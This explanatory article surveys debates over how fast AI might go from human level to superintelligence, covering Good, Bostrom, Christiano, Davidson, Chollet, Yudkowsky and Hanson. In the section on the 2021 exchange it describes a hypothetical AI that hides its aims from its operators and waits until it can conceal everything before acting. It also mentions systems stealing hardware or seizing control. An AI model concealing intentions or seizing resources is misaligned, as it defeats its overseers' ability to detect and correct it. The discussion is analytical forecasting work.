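# Fast and slow takeoff to machine superintelligence

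## What takeoff means and how its speed is measured

In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the passage from systems of roughly human-level or narrower ability to superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Forecasts of how long takeoff would last range from days to many decades, and some forecasters expect no takeoff at all. They also disagree about whether a single system would reach superintelligence alone or a whole economy of people and machines would get there together. Takeoff speed is separate from "timelines", which are forecasts of how long it will be until advanced AI arrives. Someone can expect human-level AI next year and still expect superintelligence to take another fifty years.

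Speed matters mainly because it affects what people would have time to do. Tom Davidson points out in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) that a fast takeoff would leave less time to notice warning signs and to test safety methods on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. It would also leave less time for the technology to spread beyond whoever had it first.

### Good's argument and the basic vocabulary

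The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the underlying idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that people would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

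The argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. It applies equally to a machine that needs thirty years to design its successor and one that needs an afternoon. Later writers mostly use "intelligence explosion" for the fast version, in which AI-driven acceleration compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They use "recursive self-improvement" for the loop itself, in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more. That loop can start well before any machine meets Good's definition, since a system far less able than a top scientist may still speed up some of the work.

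Narrow AI, such as a chess program, handles a limited range of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI of roughly human level across the board. Davidson defines it as AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether as one system or many working together. His cognitive tasks include any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does, so they include a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the physical repair. Davidson defines superintelligence as AI that very significantly surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "strong superintelligence" sets a much higher threshold, requiring AI to surpass the combined intellect of present-day humanity.

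AI progress has several inputs. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them and carry out experiments on them. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability; if it doubles, the same chips go twice as far. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, multiplies the two into "effective compute". For the largest training run at any moment, this gives:

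effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Suppose that in one year efficiency doubles, chips deliver 30% more computation per dollar and the budget grows by a factor of 2.5. Effective compute then rises by a factor of 6.5. Researchers' labour and experiments raise the first two terms, and money pays for all of it. Recursive self-improvement begins when AI systems start to supply some of the labour. Davidson acknowledges that the formula leaves out data and training environments. It also treats every new idea as a way to save compute, which may be wrong for ideas that enable something no amount of compute could have achieved before.

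### Three yardsticks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom measured the speed of takeoff by how long a machine takes to get from roughly human-level general intelligence to strong superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book's chapter on takeoff, describes two points along the way. The first is crossover, after which most of the inputs to further improvement come from the AI itself. The second is the point at which a single system is as capable as all of human civilisation.

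The classes are based on what institutions could do in the time available. Governments could respond to a takeoff lasting decades, and engineers could test gradually stronger systems, but hardly anyone could do anything during a takeoff lasting days. The weakness of this approach is that its starting point, human-level AI, may not be an identifiable moment, because AI is likely to overtake people in some domains long before others. Tobias Baumann, whose proposal appears in the survey *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, therefore prefers to track how quickly autonomous AI's share of world economic activity rises.

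The AI researcher Paul Christiano also measures takeoff by economic growth in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. The four years must end before the one year begins, because a year in which output doubled would normally also complete a four-year doubling, and every takeoff would then count as slow. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to the estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Even a slow takeoff therefore requires growth of about 19% a year over four years, roughly six times the recent rate. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* uses the term "no takeoff" if output never doubles within a year, though machines could still become superintelligent in that case.

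Christiano worked through a simple case in reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post that questioned the test. In his example, AI is a perfect substitute for people, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much, which raises the total from 2 units to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 as large and the total was about 1 unit. With some ordinary growth in human output, the total more than doubled over those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow.

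If AI output instead quadruples each year, total output first doubles within a single year when AI starts that year producing about half as much as people do. The total then goes from 1.5 units to 3. Over the previous four years it has risen by only about two thirds, even with human output growing 3% a year. That is less than a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast, although this case is very similar to the slow one. Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff had risen from 30% to between 40% and 50%, and he placed almost all of it on cases close to the boundary.

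Davidson mainly measures takeoff speed by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary workflow changes and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that there must also be enough compute to run as many copies of the AI as it would take to replace everyone now doing the work.

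Davidson acknowledges that the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. A one-off success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, while at 50% AI could already have transformed the economy. World output is around $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for labour, so 20% comes to about $10 trillion a year. A bigger problem is that no existing statistic measures the percentage, and new tasks keep appearing that were not on the 2020 list.

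These measures cover different periods, with Bostrom's starting roughly where Davidson's ends. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thought the larger disagreement was about the transition from AI that is hugely useful but below human level to AI that matches people. Christiano's test doesn't use any milestone of AI ability.

### Four questions that "fast or slow" runs together

In its plainest sense, takeoff speed is duration, the calendar time between two stated milestones. Some writers would instead use economic or political time, which adjusts for how quickly the economy or society is changing. Others would count how much safety work can be done in the interval, which is closer to what they care about but much harder to measure.

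A takeoff is continuous if AI ability follows roughly the path that people would have extrapolated from past progress. Katja Grace, a researcher who has studied jumps in past technologies, measures the size of a discontinuity by the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Whether a takeoff counts as continuous depends on which period people extrapolate from. Progress was much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, and anyone extrapolating from the earlier century would have failed to predict the industrial revolution.

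A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous, because a smooth curve can be steep. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in an AI-safety textbook, notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of Mount Everest, whose face is steep even though each point on it is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away. The duration of an AI takeoff is roughly the distance from human-level AI to superintelligence divided by the speed of progress. Suppose that superintelligence needs a thousand times the effective compute of human-level AI. The takeoff then lasts three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and eighteen months if it grows a hundredfold a year, with no jump in either case.

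People who expect a faster takeoff usually point to automated research. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its employees could multiply its workforce by 100,000 and might then reach vastly superhuman systems in under a year. This wouldn't require a sudden breakthrough, because a large enough workforce can make a long series of small improvements in a few months. It is uncertain, however, whether so many copies of the AI would speed up research by anything close to that factor.

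*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues against calling a smooth takeoff "slow", since it could easily be faster in calendar time. Davidson gives a mechanism for part of this. For a fixed difficulty of building AGI, if weaker systems are already useful, they help build it, so it arrives earlier than if they were useless until the last moment.

A takeoff is local if one system or project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, and distributed if the gains spread over many systems, firms and people, with none far ahead. A fast takeoff need not be local. The economist Robin Hanson disputed the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that takeoff would be local, but he thinks machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months.

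Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, the growth in what AI can do, from impact takeoff, the growth in its effects on the world, and expects that impact takeoff could be either slower or faster. Regulation, caution and habit could delay the use of capable systems for decades. Or rules could keep AI out of the economy almost entirely until a system whose aims conflict with people's seizes control, in which case the impact would come all at once. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss how slow adoption can also hold back capabilities, since products such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before developers can fix them, and people may not volunteer to test them.

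As a measure of takeoff, economic output lags particularly far behind advances in AI. In Davidson's growth model, no amount of thinking can replace certain physical inputs, such as the materials for a house, so with physical capital and technology fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra therefore suggests measuring how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would fit into each calendar year once AI had automated scientists' intellectual work. On the fast-takeoff view Cotra describes, batteries and spacecraft improve little while AI is improving itself, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months.

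### One history, several verdicts

In a hypothetical scenario, AI can readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks in year 0. The leading companies use their best systems for AI research, while hospitals, banks and regulators are slow to adopt AI. By year 8 AI matches people at everything, and by year 10 it far surpasses them.

| Year | Cognitive tasks AI could readily automate | Best AI systems | World output (year 0 = 100) |
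|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | below human level overall | 100 |
| 4 | 55% | below human level overall | 113 |
| 8 | 100% | human level | 127 |
| 9 | 100% | above the best experts in most fields | 133 |
| 10 | 100% | beyond humanity's combined intellect | 153 |
| 11 | 100% | further beyond it | 337 |

This takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's measure, which covers the two years from year 8 to year 10. It is clearly fast by Christiano's test, because output more than doubles between years 10 and 11 after growing by only about 28% over the previous four years.

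Davidson's interval is eight years. He sets no cut-off between fast and slow for this measure, but eight years is slower than his median guess of about three. His second measure is the ratio between one doubling time of world output and the next. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. In this history, output takes a little over ten years to double for the first time and, at the final year's pace, under eleven months to double again. The ratio is about 12, so the takeoff looks very fast by this measure, though it looks rather slow by the first.

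The table doesn't show how local the takeoff was, since one company might own all the leading systems or twenty might have similar ones. It also doesn't show whether the takeoff was continuous, because ability could have climbed along a smooth curve even though annual growth in output rises from 15% to 120%. An economist watching only the last column would have seen just a good year in year 9, with 5% growth, even though machines were already ahead of the best experts in most fields.

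The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose that fairly narrow systems spread through the economy and raise growth to 20% a year for four years, just enough to double output. Then a single project takes its system from human level to strong superintelligence over a weekend. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test and fast by Bostrom's measure. The weekend matters more for people who want time to react, although the four years of rapid growth would at least have given them some warning.

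## Arguments from the nature of intelligence for and against a sudden jump

Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once a machine could design machines, an intelligence explosion "will clearly occur", and in 1965 he wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow. Much of the later debate is about what he left out of the argument.

### Good's inference, step by step

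Written out in full, the argument is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. Its successor can do the same, and so on.
5. So there will be an intelligence explosion.

The first two steps are a definition and a fairly safe observation. The third nearly follows from them. If people managed to build the first machine, a better designer should manage to build a better one, provided a better one is possible and the designer wants to build it. Good (1962) remarked that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

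The main gap in the argument comes before the conclusion, because each machine in a series can be better than the last without the total improvement ever being large. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor scores 110, and each later gain is half the previous one. The successors score 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, never reaching 120. If each machine is instead 10% better than its predecessor, the twenty-fifth successor is more than ten times as able as the first machine. Both series satisfy the first four steps, so those steps alone don't determine how much the machines improve overall.

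Longer design times could also prevent an intelligence explosion. If each machine is 10% better than the last but takes 10% longer to design, ability rises by the same amount every year.

The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis". It holds that, among systems of a certain kind, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. The thesis fails in the series that stalls below 120, because each gain is only half as large as the one before. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated this as the central open problem and tried to restate it in terms of investment.

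### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

An AI system, or the people running it, can invest in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and then use some of the resulting mental work to produce larger, faster or better-designed minds. Yudkowsky calls the gains from each round "returns on cognitive reinvestment."

He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes.

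The chain reaction grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. Without them, k was only 0.9946. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how soon returns arrive as well as how large they are. An AI system could get prompt returns by rewriting its own code or renting more servers, but returns from better chips would arrive late if someone still had to build the factory.

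Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI must behave like uranium. He uses k to separate three views about AI:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing. If *w* units of work bring a return of log *w*, an AI that invests a million units gets about 14 back, and reinvesting those 14 raises the return by only about 0.00001. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy.
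- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI systems join a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries. Growth speeds up gradually, and no single system contributes more than a tiny part of the total. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, his opponent in a 2008 debate about takeoff.
- **Explosion (prompt k well above 1).** The first system with sustainable returns rewrites its software and buys or steals far more hardware. By the time those easy gains run out, it is able enough to invent new manufacturing technology and build faster processors.

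Yudkowsky expects an explosion mainly because an AI system could use its gains to improve its own mind. People have benefited from agriculture, science and computers, but they have never been able to use those gains to get larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. He infers that an AI's growth curve should be steeper than humanity's, which is plausible as long as such changes help at all. How much steeper depends on how much they help, and human history offers no direct evidence because nobody has been able to make them. He looks for indirect evidence in the evolution of the human brain.

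Astral Codex Ten recounts a related argument that Yudkowsky put, half hypothetically, to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected computer chips to keep improving at their historical pace even after superintelligence. Minds running a million times faster than ours would experience the equivalent of the time from Socrates' birth to Alan Turing's death in 20.9 hours. They probably wouldn't still take a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips, since the historical pace comes from a period when human thought ran at a constant speed. But chips wouldn't arrive a million times sooner either, because factories and experiments would soon limit the pace.

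### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom expressed the problem as a formula in *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. It can come from the developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes.

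Suppose the system now does nearly all the work of improving itself, and its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear, as in the example of machines that take longer and longer to design. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential.

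Bostrom's formula is true by definition, because recalcitrance is effort divided by progress. If a huge effort produced little improvement, he could say that recalcitrance had been high. His argument therefore depends on his reasons for thinking that recalcitrance might be low around the human level.

One argument for a sudden jump is that a project might lack only a single crucial idea. Once someone found it, the system could go from well below human level to well above it without stopping in between. Bostrom also imagines a system that has special-purpose techniques and a capacity for general reasoning. The reasoning improves for years without affecting performance, because the special techniques still work better, and then it overtakes them. However, if the system always uses whichever method works better, its performance starts rising faster when the reasoning overtakes the special techniques,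 but it doesn't jump.

Bostrom also thinks that people overestimate the differences in human intelligence because they mostly compare themselves with one another. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small, and an AI system might cross it quickly. But crossing it could still take a lot of engineering, and we can't infer how much from the comparison with animals.

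A system that could read well might also absorb most of humanity's written knowledge very quickly. In 2014 this was a better reason to expect a sudden jump than it is now, because developers already train language models on much of the public internet, which leaves later systems less to gain suddenly from it.

### Hardware overhang

Another of Bostrom's reasons is what he and others call a hardware overhang. If software turns out to be the last piece of human-level AI, the world may by then have far more computing power than one such system needs. The system could then expand onto existing machines without waiting for new ones. This expansion is also one source of quick returns in Yudkowsky's explosion scenario.

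The overhang would be largest if a small team found the right program while running it on modest equipment. It would be much smaller if developers were already using the largest computing clusters they could afford, as the leading ones now do. But there is also a second kind of overhang, because training a model takes far more compute than running it. If a company trained a human-level model with 10²⁷ operations over 100 days, and one copy working at human speed needed 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same chips could run about a million copies as soon as training ended.

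Having a million human-level researchers is different from having one superhuman researcher. In 2021 Yudkowsky imagined developers making a working artificial brain a hundred times larger by adding a hundred times as many processors. That would produce a sudden jump if ability rose steeply with size. Running more copies of a human-level system would produce one only if the copies could divide the research efficiently and had enough compute left for their experiments. The size of the overhang is fairly easy to estimate, but its effect on the speed of research is harder to estimate.

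### Chollet's case for growing friction

The deep-learning engineer François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky quoted and answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works.

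Chollet argues that general intelligence does not exist. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Human intelligence, in his view, is specialised in the problem of being human. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, and children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. He concludes that tuning a system's brain alone could not raise its intelligence indefinitely, just as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't raise a factory's output.

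The theorem doesn't support this. It averages over every possible problem, including those in worlds without patterns. In such a world, a coin that had landed heads a thousand times in a row would be as likely as ever to land tails. The real world has patterns, and some methods find more of them than others. Yudkowsky compares a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance with one that estimates the chance from earlier tosses. The second rule works well for many more coins, and a person who can also notice alternating heads and tails does well in still more cases. A system can therefore be much more general than people without being good at every conceivable problem.

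Chollet's argument that minds need experience is more convincing. Yudkowsky agrees that they need some, but points out that getting it could take three days rather than three decades. AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after playing against itself for three days. But Go is a very favourable case, because a computer can simulate a complete game perfectly and with little compute. Computers can't simulate biology that way. AI research is somewhere in between, because its experiments run on computers but can use a great deal of compute.

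Chollet also points out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have correspondingly exceptional power over the world. Yudkowsky replies that even Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than average. Human brains are so similar that we can infer little from their differences about what a very different mind could do. This is a good reply to Chollet's claim of impossibility, but it doesn't show that a much larger or faster mind would be much more capable.

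The essay's most important argument is that friction limits self-improvement. Chollet thinks that civilisation as a whole improves AI, using books, computers and mathematics as well as brains, and that a better brain would be just one more tool. Self-improving processes are already common. Robots help to make better robots, empires use their conquests to conquer more, and investors reinvest their profits. Chollet argues that these processes don't grow explosively because other parts of the system become bottlenecks, returns diminish and opposing forces respond. He says progress in physics, mathematics and medicine has been roughly linear for decades.

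Yudkowsky answers that world output has long grown exponentially, because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks. He broadly accepts that scientific progress has recently been linear, but blames human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to slow a single unified machine. In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with some of Chollet's essay but thinks science has been accelerating, since scientists use each advance to make further ones.

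Part of this dispute is about what to measure. An economy can grow exponentially while important discoveries arrive at a constant rate, and Astral Codex Ten mentions research suggesting that science has needed exponentially more researchers to sustain a constant rate of discovery. That pattern fits Chollet's diminishing returns, but it doesn't rule out an explosion, because AI systems could themselves supply an exponentially growing number of researchers. The outcome depends on whether the number and quality of those researchers grow faster than the problems get harder.

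Chollet also claims that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but whose computers don't speed up. He guesses that they might progress only 50 times faster, because they would have to make do with smaller and quicker experiments. This friction would absorb 95% of the speed-up, but a decade of progress would still take only about ten weeks. So friction can be severe without preventing an intelligence explosion. To prevent one, it has to keep growing about as fast as the systems improve.

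Yudkowsky also doubts that a civilisation's combined effort is as formidable as Chollet suggests. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of players who coordinated their moves through an online forum. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human brains combine poorly, presumably because speech is a slow way to share thoughts. AI systems might share theirs much faster. But if the difficulty was instead that a chess game doesn't divide neatly into thousands of parts, some research problems may not either, and a million copies of a human-level system would be less than a million times as useful as one.

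### Christiano's argument from precursors

Christiano accepts that AI will eventually improve itself very quickly, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky about what happens before then. In his essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argues that before anyone can build an incredibly capable system, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one. People will put the slightly worse system to work because it will be nearly as useful, so the world will already be changing very fast by the time the incredibly capable system arrives.

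He puts the argument in economic terms. Suppose a project could raise a certain sum to train a system capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on a system that could only transform the world, because its owner would have earned enormous profits for those six months. Competition therefore tends to replace a single jump with a series of smaller steps.

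The same reasoning applies to recursive self-improvement. Christiano expects that before any system is great at improving AI, there will be systems that are mediocre at it, and people will use those too. Each generation speeds up the next a little more. Progress may become extremely fast, but it accelerates gradually rather than jumping overnight from ordinary research to superintelligence.

Precursors of some kind will very likely exist, but it is less clear that they will be nearly as useful as the systems that follow, or that anyone will use them in time.

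### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay, and the two then argued about it in an online chat. Most of the transcript, which MIRI (2021) published, is about whether small improvements in technology can add up to a sudden change in AI's effect on the world.

Yudkowsky thinks AI capabilities can jump suddenly. He says nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% of its transactions. Similarly, an hour before Fermi's reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did, but it wasn't 95% as good a source of energy. Yudkowsky expects general intelligence to follow a similar pattern because he thinks it has a core set of abilities that, once combined, work across almost every field. His favourite evidence is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano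 replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful and so would add any valuable ability early if it were easy to develop.

A system's behaviour could also change suddenly while its intelligence rises smoothly, if its circumstances contain a threshold. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants to act against its operators and can conceal 95% of what it is doing. It would wait, because they might still catch it. A slightly better system that could conceal everything would act at once. This scenario depends on the system having such aims and on its operators failing to notice them.

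Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where there is a "very huge gap" between multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. At 0.999, each neutron leads to a total of about a thousand before the chain dies out, while at 1.001 the number grows without limit. He thinks AI may go from mediocre to great at improving itself in only a month, or even an hour.

But factors of 0.999 and 1.001 differ mainly in where the process ends up. Growth just above the threshold is slow, at 0.1% per round. It looks sudden in a reactor with prompt neutrons because the rounds are so short. If a round of AI improvement took a month, a factor of 1.001 would take about 58 years to double a system's ability. Such a threshold leads to a sudden takeoff only if the rounds are very short or the factor quickly rises well above 1. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, the factor rises because the developers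 get excited by an early success and give the system ten times as many processors.

Scott Alexander, the writer of Astral Codex Ten, raises another problem with the reactor comparison. A reactor constantly loses neutrons, but an AI system can keep its earlier improvements. Any system that can go on improving itself is therefore past the threshold in some sense, and what matters is how long each improvement takes. Alexander imagines that Elon Musk has an immortal, editable computer brain and spends a year on a first breakthrough that raises his IQ by one point. The next might take longer because he has already made the easiest improvement, or less time because he is now slightly smarter, and an explosion requires the second effect to be larger.

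Christiano's forecast starts when AI has made people and machines together twice as good at advancing AI. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. If this pattern continued, all the remaining doublings would fit into a single year, so the takeoff he predicts is still quick. But he expects AI to overtake human researchers when it advances AI about as fast as they do, and he sees no reason for this to happen only once AI can double its ability in ten seconds. If one system could take off in a day, he says, then years earlier there would have been a system that could do it in a month, and that system would have taken off first.

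Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the overall speed of AI progress well enough to say when the two were equal. He also asked whether Christiano's forecast would fail if AI sped up everything except the human gatekeepers. Christiano said he meant total progress, including whatever bottlenecks existed in practice. He conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research and then one day became willing.

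Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether people would use the precursors. Yudkowsky thought that regulation keeps useful technology out of the economy. He argued that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months, and that AI might destroy the world before most people can buy a self-driving car. Christiano thought it improbable that every country would turn down better factories, robots, solar panels and computers. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger against a test based on world output than against the claim that precursors will speed up AI research, since a company can use its own systems internally without permission to sell them.

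Yudkowsky's other objection was that investors often don't know which approach will work. The Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor were odd prototypes on the edge of much larger fields, and he saw AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero's predecessor, the same way. Christiano replied that Go programs had improved so quickly because a large laboratory had entered a field previously led by individual programmers. He didn't expect that to happen in an industry with trillions of dollars of research behind it. But he said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if cumulative spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

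Successive language models had improved fairly steadily at predicting text, but in written comments on the debate, the writer Gwern Branwen objected that nobody could have used this trend to predict when the models would become useful. Alexander gives a similar example in which an AI system's IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Christiano answered that he would make gradual forecasts for any measure people cared about, including revenue and the number of jobs AI could do, and that Yudkowsky should suggest another measure if he rejected all of those.

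Christiano and Yudkowsky had difficulty finding a disagreement to bet on because their forecasts for most ordinary years are similar. Christiano expects steady progress that becomes extremely fast, while Yudkowsky expects fairly steady progress until a sudden catastrophe. They eventually found one disagreement to bet on, about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky has the greater burden of proof, because Christiano has to assume only that progress continues through a series of increasingly useful systems, while Yudkowsky has to assume a gap before superintelligence in which better technology brings almost no benefit.

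Alexander is right that this is the more specific claim, at least for research assistance. A system that can write code or run experiments is useful well before it can manage a whole research programme. Concealment is different because a nearly hidden plan can fail where a completely hidden one succeeds, so a threshold in one ability doesn't imply a threshold in the others.

### What logic settles and what needs evidence

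Good's "unquestionably" and Chollet's "impossible" are both too strong on logical grounds alone. Even if every machine can design a better one, Good's conclusion doesn't follow if returns diminish quickly enough. Chollet's conclusion doesn't follow from the existence of bottlenecks, because a process can lose most of its potential speed and still be very fast. The existence of a precursor also doesn't prove that the precursor will be useful. The remaining premises are empirical, and observations could count against each of them.

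| Premise | Conclusion it supports | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements in AI make further improvements come faster | Intelligence explosion | AI does more and more of the research, but progress slows down |
| More or better researchers can make up for limited compute | Fast software progress | Large increases in AI labour barely help when compute is fixed |
| Systems just below some threshold are of little use | Sudden jump | Weaker systems already do a steadily growing share of AI research |
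| People build and use precursors as soon as they are valuable | Gradual takeoff | A small project using a neglected method overtakes the whole industry |
| Friction grows as fast as AI improves | No explosion | Progress keeps accelerating without a matching increase in human effort or compute |

Some of these premises can be true in combinations that neither side emphasises. If returns are high and precursors are useful, takeoff could be fast and continuous. If returns are low but there is a threshold, a single breakthrough could produce a sudden jump in capability, followed by decades of slow improvement.

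## Individual, collective and global intelligence

Good and Yudkowsky wrote about a machine that improves itself, while Chollet thought that civilisation as a whole does the improving. If Chollet is right, takeoff may never centre on a single machine. One program could become superintelligent, but so could a population of copies or a network of companies, people and machines. These would grow in different ways, and some would be much harder to notice than others.

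### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to the summary of his definition in EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*. The outside world would seem very slow to it. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. It can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice.

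A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, such a system's overall performance must vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Humanity already solves problems that no single person could, but today's civilisation can't count as a collective superintelligence because it is one of the current systems that a superintelligence would have to outperform.

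The forms of intelligence are good at different things. A collective is well suited to searching ten million lines of code for a known kind of mistake, since each member can check a few pages. If a calculation has a million steps and each depends on the one before, a faster mind helps but extra members don't. Even a million chimpanzees thinking a million times faster would probably not invent calculus. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, notes that a collective can improve by adding members or by organising them better. Better organisation needs no new hardware or cleverer members, so it could in principle happen quickly.

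### Two meanings of "global"

Writers on takeoff use "global" in two senses. In one, it is the opposite of "local", and a global takeoff is a distributed one. Yudkowsky uses it this way in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of posts from a dispute between the two men, when he proposes "Local vs. Global Takeoff" as a better title for one of Hanson's contributions.

The other sense comes from the idea of a "global brain", which the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and others have developed. They treat all the people and machines on the internet as parts of one problem-solving system, roughly as neurons are parts of a brain. This idea concerns how the parts work together and implies nothing about the speed of a takeoff. A thousand competing AI companies could make the world economy double every few months without forming anything like a single mind, and the network of people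 and machines could get steadily better at solving problems for centuries without a takeoff.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky held their debate in late 2008 on a blog they shared, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller, and debated again in person in 2011. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. Sometimes a set of tools can improve one another in a loop, and UberTool plans to spend millions pushing such a set through a rapid burst of improvement. It will keep the main results to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. He wrote that such bursts usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

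Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team worked on this, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have made much difference. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

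Hanson then listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if earlier wins make later ones easier. It tends to be smaller if competitors buy from one another, share standards or can find out what the others are doing. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry spread to many groups. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily.

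Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list but thought it left out the most important ones. He added "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He used this, together with the way early gains build on themselves, to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. A computer mouse saves a programmer time but doesn't improve the programmer's brain. Yudkowsky also thought competitors with very different designs would differ more in how well they did. They would presumably also find it harder to copy one another.

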